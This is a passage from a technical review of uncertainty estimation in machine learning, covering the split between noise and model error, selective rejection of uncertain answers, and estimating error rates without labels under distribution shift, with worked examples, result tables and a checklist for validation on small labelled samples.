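Noise and the variance of the plausible values had a true rank correlation of 0.42, so accurate estimates of them would also be somewhat correlated. The last three columns of the table show how much correlation each method added, calculated as the correlation between its two estimates minus the true correlation between noise and each measure of epistemic uncertainty.

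| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, variance of plausible values | Excess, expected model error | Excess, actual model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process on a network's features | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Boosted trees with evidential output | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

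An ordinary ensemble added no false correlation between its estimates of noise and model error when measured against the variance of the plausible values. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the two estimates are less mixed than the earlier benchmark suggested. But the false correlation is larger for measures that include the network's own failures, and those measures matter more to someone looking for mistakes.

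These results support part of de Jong and colleagues' reply, because noise and a shortage of data occurred together and good estimates correlated. But the results don't explain the earlier values of 0.78 to 0.99. The new tasks all involve regression, where a network can return its prediction and its variance separately. In classification, the same scores determine both the average entropy and the disagreement, so the two may be harder to separate. The results also depend on the distributions the functions came from, although the methods ranked fairly similarly across them.

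Another experiment by Wizgall and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that detecting unfamiliar images is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained the methods on white wines and measured whether uncertainty was higher for red ones. At first, the best methods were mostly the same as in the main test. But when they compared red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, ordinary ensembles detected red wine best, with an AUROC of 0.67, while the two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates scored about 0.54. A method can therefore detect one kind of unfamiliar input without accurately estimating what the model doesn't know.

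### An estimate trained on human disagreement

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) obtained the epistemic and aleatoric estimates from different parts of a model instead of splitting one quantity into two. The model first predicts several concepts in a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food or the service, and then uses these predictions to estimate the overall rating. Five small networks share a frozen language model, and each gives a probability for every concept. The credal prediction is the interval from the lowest probability to the highest, and the variance of the five probabilities is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained to predict how often human annotators could not judge the concept, gives the aleatoric estimate.

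On a set of restaurant reviews, epistemic uncertainty was higher when the predicted rating was wrong. Its rank correlation with error was between 0.25 and 0.30 for the smaller language models. Because each answer is either right or wrong, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.77 for the most accurate of these models. That model's correlation of 0.302 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. The aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but it had a correlation of up to 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept as unknown. When the aleatoric estimate had no dedicated output, that correlation fell to 0.356, while the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error hardly changed.

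These results show that two estimates from one system can carry different information, but they don't rule out an effect of noise on errors. The annotators were unsure about concepts such as how loud a restaurant was, while the errors concerned the overall rating. A review that says only "Disappointing." gives no information about the food but makes the rating fairly easy to predict. Mukherjee and colleagues split the reviews at the median of each estimate, and the accuracies fit this explanation.

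| Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% |
| High | Low | 56.6% |
| Low | High | 85.7% |
| High | High | 65.3% |

The model was more accurate on reviews with more ambiguous concepts, at both levels of epistemic uncertainty. If the ambiguity had been noise in the rating itself, it should have lowered accuracy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the method separates noise from model error in a single label, though it does support disagreement as a moderate sign of error and training on human judgements as a way to predict human disagreement.

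Annotators' disagreement is also an imperfect measure of noise. De Jong and colleagues point out that people may disagree because the features that settle the answer are present but hard to spot. A better judge, human or machine, could then remove some of the apparent noise.

### What counts as irreducible

All of these tests assume that noise and lack of knowledge are two definite quantities. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the terms for them, "aleatoric uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty", each refer to several quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training data, or the average entropy of an ensemble's members. Epistemic uncertainty can mean uncertainty about the model's parameters, the reduction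 in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, or the mutual information.

If aleatoric uncertainty means the total randomness in the training data, it grows without limit as someone keeps tossing a fair coin to estimate its bias, even though the uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict in a similar way. ICLR Blogposts describes a learner that has narrowed the possible models to two, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between the models, but close to the minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data.

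Bickford Smith and colleagues offer a more exact definition of reducible uncertainty:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

How much of a model's uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, how the model learns, and how people choose new data. It also depends on the definition of reducible. When someone fits a straight line to a curve, the bias is irreducible under a definition that allows only straight lines, but reducible under one that allows curves.

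It also matters which inputs the definition allows. For the blurred photographs, of which 60% show cats, the noise is 0.673 given the pixels. A better camera would change this:

noise with the old camera = average noise with the new camera + information in the new details

If the new camera makes the animal obvious in half of these photographs and adds nothing to the rest, the average noise falls from 0.673 to 0.337. If it makes every animal obvious, the noise falls to 0. The original noise is therefore irreducible for an engineer who has to use the old photographs, but partly or wholly reducible for one who can buy a better camera.

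The same issue arises when language models can ask questions. Uncertainty about when *The Office* ended is noise given only the question's wording, but one follow-up question could remove it. An ICLR Blogposts article cites an older argument from engineering that calling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic only communicates whether a person intends to reduce it.

Despite this objection, the earlier results still have a definite meaning, because De Jong and colleagues and Wizgall and colleagues both state which inputs they allow and what they mean by each term. But the objection does imply that a result about one of the quantities may not apply to another. For example, the excess correlation of an ordinary ensemble ranged from −0.07 to 0.22, depending only on which definition of epistemic uncertainty Wizgall and colleagues used.

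Even with an exact definition, the true value is rarely available, because nobody can train on unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat the average entropy and the mutual information as estimates that may be very inaccurate when training data are scarce. They attribute the high correlations found by Mucsányi and colleagues to this estimation error. In some earlier experiments with small datasets, assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using the mutual information.

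### What remains of the distinction

People can still ask which action would reduce the uncertainty about a particular prediction. De Jong and colleagues give the example of two photographs that a classifier can't identify. One clearly shows an unfamiliar object, so a person or a better model might recognise it. In the other, something hides the object, so someone would need to take another picture. Both uncertainties can be reduced, but in different ways, and a user who confused them would waste effort. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if no further action is possible and someone has to decide immediately.

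Mutual information can be useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next, even when it is a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing by mutual information gave better models than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy was the better estimate of that long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information is a better guide to how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

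Some tasks need a different division. Toure and Stephens split an ensemble's disagreement by class. Each class contributes approximately the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice its average probability. For the two members that give "cat" 0.9 and 0.6, the variance is 0.0225 for both classes, so "cat" contributes 0.015 and "dog" 0.045. The sum of 0.060 is close to the exact mutual information of 0.063. In photographs of the retina, they used the contributions of the two most serious grades of diabetic eye disease as a score to decide which cases to refer to a doctor. When the model kept 80% of the cases, it classified 30.2% of the serious ones among them as safe, compared with 33.9% when they used total disagreement. With Monte Carlo dropout instead of a learned distribution over weights, the score was hardly better than total disagreement over the whole range of referral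 rates.

Separating noise from model error may bring little benefit for finding wrong answers on familiar kinds of data. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet in *probly*. When they rejected the predictions with the highest total uncertainty, a single ordinary network did nearly as well as the best methods. When they used epistemic uncertainty to detect images unlike the training data, ensembles and some other methods did clearly better. This fits the inherent-noise argument, since a user who wants to avoid all errors has no reason to remove noise from the score.

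Bias still makes model error hard to identify. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), a response to Bickford Smith and colleagues, proposes adding a bias term to the terms for variance and entropy. Because the bias term compares the model with an outside standard, it can include mistakes that all the ensemble members share, but it can't be calculated from the model's predictions alone.

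Reducible uncertainty also differs from reducible error. Suppose a network gives the wrong animal a probability of 0.6 on one photograph, and training on more photographs from the same biased source raises this to 0.95. The network's entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20, which means much of its uncertainty was reducible, but its loss on that photograph rises from 0.92 to 3.00. An estimate that perfectly predicted the fall in uncertainty would not have predicted the rise in error.

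## Using uncertainty in place of labelled tests

The three views also disagree on whether the link between uncertainty and error is strong and stable enough to use. One application is to reject a model's uncertain answers, which requires wrong answers to be generally more uncertain than correct ones. Another is to estimate the model's overall error rate without labels, which requires the average uncertainty to match that rate, regardless of how individual answers rank. People most want to do both on new kinds of data, where they have no labels yet and the link is least reliable.

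### The ideal rejection curve and the shortfall from it

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, analyses how far rejection falls short of the ideal. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, and the user keeps a share c of its answers. In the ideal order, every right answer comes before every wrong one, so

ideal accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

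In the earlier example of ten photographs, a is 0.7. Someone who keeps eight answers can reach an accuracy of at most 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and someone who keeps five can reach 1. The network's five most confident answers had an accuracy of 0.80, so the shortfall there is 0.20. Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit for it:

shortfall ≤ noise + model error + ordering error + sampling error

- Noise is how often the best possible classifier would be wrong on the kept inputs.
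- Model error is how much more often the actual classifier is wrong on them.
- Ordering error is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong inputs. It compares the kept inputs with an equally large set on which the classifier has the highest chance of being right.
- Sampling error is the chance difference between the test set and the population it comes from.

They add a further allowance for imperfect training and distribution shift.

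The earlier example with two groups of inputs shows how the terms work. Clear inputs make up 80% and have labels that are wrong 2% of the time, while the rest are noisy, with labels split 60/40. The classifier confidently gives the less common answer on 5% of the clear inputs. It is right on 86.6% of all inputs, so rejecting 20% of them could ideally remove every error and leave an accuracy of 100%. Rejecting the noisy 20% leaves an accuracy of 93.2%, which is 6.8 percentage points lower. Label noise accounts for 2 points of this gap and model error for 5% × (98% − 2%) = 4.8 points.

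The best order would put the confident mistakes last and keep a few noisy inputs in their place, raising the accuracy to 96.1%, so the ordering error is 2.9 points. The three terms add up to 9.7 points, more than the actual shortfall of 6.8, because noise and model error already account for every wrong answer among the kept inputs and the ordering error overlaps with them. The formula is therefore more useful for listing the causes than for measuring how much each one contributes. In this example, a better order could remove 2.9 points of the shortfall, and the other 3.9 would remain in any order based on the inputs alone.

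Sampling error depends on how many answers the user checks. With 800 kept answers, the measured accuracy would typically be about 0.9 points away from the true 93.2%. With 80, it would be about 2.8 points away.

### Which changes reduced the shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot tested the causes of the shortfall by changing one at a time. On artificial data in the shape of two interlocking crescents, the shortfall grew when they made the crescents overlap more, which adds noise. It shrank when they replaced logistic regression with a small neural network, which reduces model error. On photographs, the shortfall was likewise larger for images that human labellers disagreed about and smaller for larger networks.

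They also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives the average shortfall over all values of c. For a random order, this average is −a log a, so the accuracies determine the last two columns.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average shortfall | Shortfall of a random order | PRR |
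|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.65 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.63 |

The larger model had a smaller shortfall, as Rabanser and Papernot expected. But it also made fewer mistakes, so its shortfall would have been smaller even with a random order. The PRR, which corrects for this, is nearly the same for both sizes. The larger model was therefore no better at ranking its mistakes as uncertain.

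Noise made a much bigger difference. On the quarter of MMLU questions with the least noise, judged by how well people and language models agreed, the smaller model's average shortfall was 0.018. On the noisiest quarter it was 0.316. A random order has an average shortfall of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the PRR on the noisiest quarter was at most 0.14. Some of these questions may be difficult rather than ambiguous, since difficulty can also make people and models disagree.

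Rabanser and Papernot compared ordinary confidence with three alternatives meant to reduce the ordering error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling hardly changed the shortfall, a training method that relabels doubtful examples reduced it slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. An ensemble also helped Gemma 3, but temperature scaling did not. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which compares the predictions a single network makes at different stages of its training.

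### Why rescaling confidence cannot repair the order

Many calibration methods adjust a network's confidences without changing their order. In the ten-photograph example, the network is wrong about photograph 4, with a confidence of 0.95, and right about photograph 5, with a confidence of 0.92. A correction might lower these values to 0.80 and 0.76, but a user who keeps the four most confident answers would still keep the mistake. Whatever share of answers the user keeps, the correction doesn't change which ones they are, so their accuracy and the shortfall stay the same. The correction only helps the user choose a threshold, because a confidence of 0.80 now means something closer to an 80% chance of being right.

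Temperature scaling can change the order of answers by confidence when there are three or more classes, because confidence then depends on how far each of the other classes is behind the top one. Suppose a network gives one photograph raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another 0, −0.1 and −3. Its confidence is 0.58 in the first answer and 0.51 in the second. Dividing all the scores by 3 changes these values to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are too rare to help much. Some other methods make the order worse by giving every answer in a range the same confidence, which discards the order within that range.

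Correcting the order in which confidence ranks predictions requires information that the confidence lacks. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from an image classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was wrong. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, this network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew during training, which suggests that the confidence was missing useful information. For ensembles, the advantage hardly changed, but the plots show only the change since the start of training, so the small network may have had an advantage from the beginning. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes on a language model's activations could detect mistakes that repeated answers did not reveal.

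### Estimating error from average confidence or disagreement

A calibrated classifier's error rate is one minus its average confidence, so a user can estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs. The estimate can be accurate even if confidence ranks the inputs poorly, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. If the classifier is overconfident on average, the estimate is too low. On the ten photographs, the average confidence is 0.83, which implies an error rate of 17%, but the true rate is 30%.

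Another method is to train two networks and count how often their answers differ. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture. Two networks that are each wrong on 34% of images could differ on between 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, and 68%, if they are never wrong about the same image. In practice, the disagreement was close to the error rate. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

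| Difference between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows matter most in practice because they don't require a second labelled training set. Disagreement was about 3 points lower than the test error in those rows.

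When Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth and other settings of the networks, disagreement also tracked error, generally accounting for more than 85% of the variation in error rate. Part of this came from the large difference between networks trained with and without altered copies of the images. Within each group, disagreement accounted for around 70% of the variation.

### When disagreement equals error

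Calibration explains why the two figures can match. Imagine training a very large number of networks that differ only in their random choices. On one group of photographs, 90% of the networks answer "cat" and 10% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree if the first answers "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse:

disagreement = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

Suppose the votes are calibrated, so that 90% of these photographs show cats. A randomly picked network is wrong if it answers "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog:

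error = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

For any share of votes q, both figures are 2q(1 − q). If they are equal in every group, they are also equal over the whole dataset.

Disagreement matches error across the group, not for each photograph. If a photograph in this group shows a cat, 10% of the networks are wrong about it, and if it shows a dog, 90% are. The disagreement is 18% in both cases, so it can be used to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. The estimate is of a single network's error. A majority vote of all the networks would be wrong on only 10% of the group.

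Disagreement between networks fails as an estimate of test error when the labels are almost evenly split but every network gives the same answer. Suppose 51% of a group of photographs show cats, and every network answers "cat" for all of them. The networks' disagreement is zero, but their error rate is 49%. Their votes are badly calibrated, since 100% of them are for "cat" and only 51% of the photographs show cats.

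Average confidence could still be correct here. If every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51, the implied error rate is 49%, but counting votes discards these probabilities. Jiang and colleagues point out that their theory also works for one calibrated network if its answers are drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. With a probability of 0.51, two such draws differ about half the time, and a single draw is wrong about as often. But neither method can reveal confident mistakes that all the networks share.

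The coin-toss problem may have been small in these experiments because CIFAR-10 has little noise. The networks also fitted their training labels almost perfectly, including any noisy ones, which may have made them disagree more on ambiguous images. Networks that learn only the most common answer for such images would agree more often, making the error look smaller.

### The objection that the method is circular

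Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that an ensemble's expected disagreement is the error rate predicted by its own probabilities. Claiming that disagreement equals the actual error rate therefore comes close to assuming that the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, and checking that assumption requires labels.

Suppose 70% of a group of photographs show cats, but an ensemble gives each one only a 0.2 probability of showing a cat. If its answers are random draws from its probabilities, two answers for the same photograph will disagree 32% of the time. The error rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, but detecting this gap requires labels.

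Jiang and colleagues accept that checking calibration with labels would defeat the purpose of the method. They suggest that users can probably assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested this by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even on the CIFAR-10 test set, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

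But the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was a good guide to which groups of images had more errors, even though it didn't equal the error rate. The calibration theory doesn't fully explain this regularity. In Jiang and colleagues' first row, for example, the theory allowed a gap of up to 4.4 points between disagreement and error, given the measured calibration error, but the actual gap was 1.2.

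Kirsch and Gal conclude that anyone with labels might as well use them to measure the error rate directly. That is true for a single test, but someone who receives a new batch of similar data every day could label one batch, measure how disagreement relates to error, and use that relation to estimate the error on later batches. This depends on the relation staying the same when the data change.

### How the link changes under distribution shift

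Kendall and Gal found higher epistemic uncertainty on unrelated datasets but did not report whether it matched the error there. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on test data that differ from the training data, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images worked well on similar images, but calibration got much worse as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles of ten networks performed best on the distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

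Results on familiar data did not always indicate which method would work best on unfamiliar data. When Ovadia and colleagues tested methods on images of handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but gave the best probabilities on strongly shifted images. Most methods were also very confident on images that weren't digits.

The relation between uncertainty and error also depends on the type of network. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained ensembles of three small architectures on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, then turned 9% of the pixels in the test images white. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy and the highest possible entropy is 2.30.

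| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Mean entropy, clean | Mean entropy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 41% | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Convolutional | 75% | 20% | 1.07 | 1.92 |
| Transformer | 65% | 20% | 0.90 | 1.12 |

On the corrupted images, the convolutional network and the transformer were equally accurate, but the transformer was far less uncertain. The fully connected network was twice as accurate as the transformer but more uncertain. Uncertainty would therefore be a poor way to choose between these networks.

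Within each architecture, entropy rose as accuracy fell, but at very different rates. The convolutional network's entropy rose by 0.85 as its accuracy fell by 55 percentage points. At that rate, the transformer's entropy rise of 0.22 would imply a loss of about 14 points, but it lost 45. The rate also varied by dataset. The same corruption raised the transformer's entropy by 0.63 on handwritten digits, although its accuracy fell slightly less than on the photographs. Linander and colleagues conclude that the relation has to be measured for each architecture and dataset.

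Shift also weakened rejection in later tests. Rabanser and Papernot found in 2025 that the shortfall from the ideal curve grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, and when they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital outside its training data. In both cases, a user who kept the same share of answers would have kept more mistakes.

The shortfall also grows when a model makes more mistakes, so a larger shortfall doesn't prove that the order got worse. If accuracy fell from 95% to 70% and the PRR stayed at 0.65, the average shortfall would rise from 0.017 to 0.087. Rank correlation gives more direct evidence about order. In the 2026 study of matching points between images, aleatoric uncertainty had a much lower rank correlation with error on the dataset that probably differed more from the training data, while the correlation for epistemic uncertainty stayed high. Shift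 can therefore worsen the order given by one uncertainty estimate without worsening the order given by another from the same system.

### Label-free estimates under shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared their own method with average confidence and disagreement. Their method needs labelled examples of the familiar data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of those examples below it equals the error rate on them. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new examples below the same threshold.

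For the ten photographs, the error rate is 30%, so the threshold lies just above the third-lowest confidence, at about 0.72. If 45% of a new set of photographs had confidence below 0.72, the estimated error rate would be 45%. The estimate can be right even when some answers below the threshold are correct, as long as the same number above it are wrong. Here, photograph 9 is a right answer below the threshold and photograph 4 is a mistake above it.

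The table shows the average gap between each method's estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points. All three methods used temperature scaling, which doesn't affect disagreement. In the last two rows, a network sorts pictures of living things into 17 classes. The new pictures show either the subgroups it trained on or different ones, such as a new breed.

| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
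|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in each row, but it was still off by 11 points on new subgroups in one dataset and by 18 in another. These results are from 2022, on older networks, and newer methods may do better.

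Disagreement did much worse than average confidence on the Amazon reviews. The text of a review often fits two neighbouring star ratings about equally well, and networks that start from the same pretrained language model are likely to choose the same one. Their predicted probabilities could still reflect the uncertainty between the two. The result fits this explanation, but Garg and colleagues did not test it.

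Pretraining does not always have this effect. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes) and tested them on the other three. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error rate in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style, and often closer than for networks trained from scratch.

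### Why no label-free estimate works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Unlabelled data show how common each kind of input has become, but not whether the same inputs still have the same labels. If the new inputs could have either of two sets of labels, any label-free method gives the same estimate for both, although the error rates may differ.

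Suppose a classifier uses only the background of a photograph, answering "cat" if it is indoors and "dog" if it is outdoors. In the original data, half the animals are cats, 90% of the cats are indoors, and 30% of the dogs are indoors. Then 60% of all the photographs are indoors. The classifier is wrong on 25% of the indoor photographs and 12.5% of the outdoor ones, or 20% overall. In a new set of unlabelled photographs, 78% are indoors. There are at least two possible reasons:

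- People may be taking more photographs indoors, while the share of cats among indoor photographs stays the same, and likewise outdoors. This is called covariate shift. The error rate is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22%.
- Cats may have become more common, while cats and dogs are each indoors as often as before. This is called label shift. Cats must then be 80% of the animals, and the error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

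The photographs and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can show whether the error rate is 22% or 14%, even with more unlabelled photographs. Someone who knows the reason for the change, or who labels enough of the new photographs, can calculate the right figure.

Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the data changed. The threshold method, for example, is correct in a simple model where a misleading feature, such as the background, becomes more or less correlated with the label. In the same model, it overestimates accuracy if the genuine feature also becomes weaker in the clearest cases. Its good average results show that its assumption held approximately for many of the tested shifts, but it may not hold for a new one.

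### Checking the link on a small labelled sample

Researchers can use a modest number of labels from the data a model will be used on to test whether its error is higher where its uncertainty is higher, and whether the level of uncertainty matches the actual amount of error.

1. Decide what counts as a mistake, including whether a question can have more than one acceptable answer.

2. Draw a random sample of the new data and label it. A sample of only the uncertain answers would miss confident mistakes. With 200 labels and an error rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the truth.

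3. Check the level by comparing the error rate in the sample with the rate that the model's confidence implies. Suppose the sample has an error rate of 12% and the confidence implies 7%. If the confidence implies 8% on a much larger unlabelled set from the same source, a corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%.

4. Check the order by drawing a rejection curve and comparing it with the ideal curve, a random order, and a simple rule such as rejecting the longest questions. The number of mistakes in the sample limits the precision. With 20 mistakes among 200 answers, a measured AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

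5. Set the rejection threshold on one half of the sample and measure accuracy on the other half. With 100 labels in each half, a threshold meant to keep 80% of answers will typically keep between 76% and 84%. Then look separately at the answers it keeps. Even if 150 kept answers contain no mistakes, the true error rate among them could be as high as 2%. If that is too high, label more of the confident answers.

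6. Repeat the checks for important subgroups, such as different hospitals or types of question. Linander and colleagues used 10,000 labelled images to make a table of accuracy for each combination of total and epistemic uncertainty. A small sample can support a coarser version, with perhaps three levels of uncertainty for each subgroup. If an outside company supplies the model, subgroup checks also guard against manipulation, because Rabanser showed that a developer can alter uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while keeping accuracy high.

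7. Label a fresh sample whenever the model, the instructions given to it or the source of the data changes. A sudden change in average uncertainty is a good reason to do this early, but stable uncertainty is not a reason to skip it, since labels can change while the inputs look the same.

We can also calculate from the correction in the third step how many labels uncertainty can replace. If ρ is the correlation between uncertainty and mistakes, and unlabelled data are plentiful, the best use of uncertainty makes n labels as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without it. With 200 labels, that is equivalent to having about 240 at a correlation of 0.4 and about 390 at 0.7.
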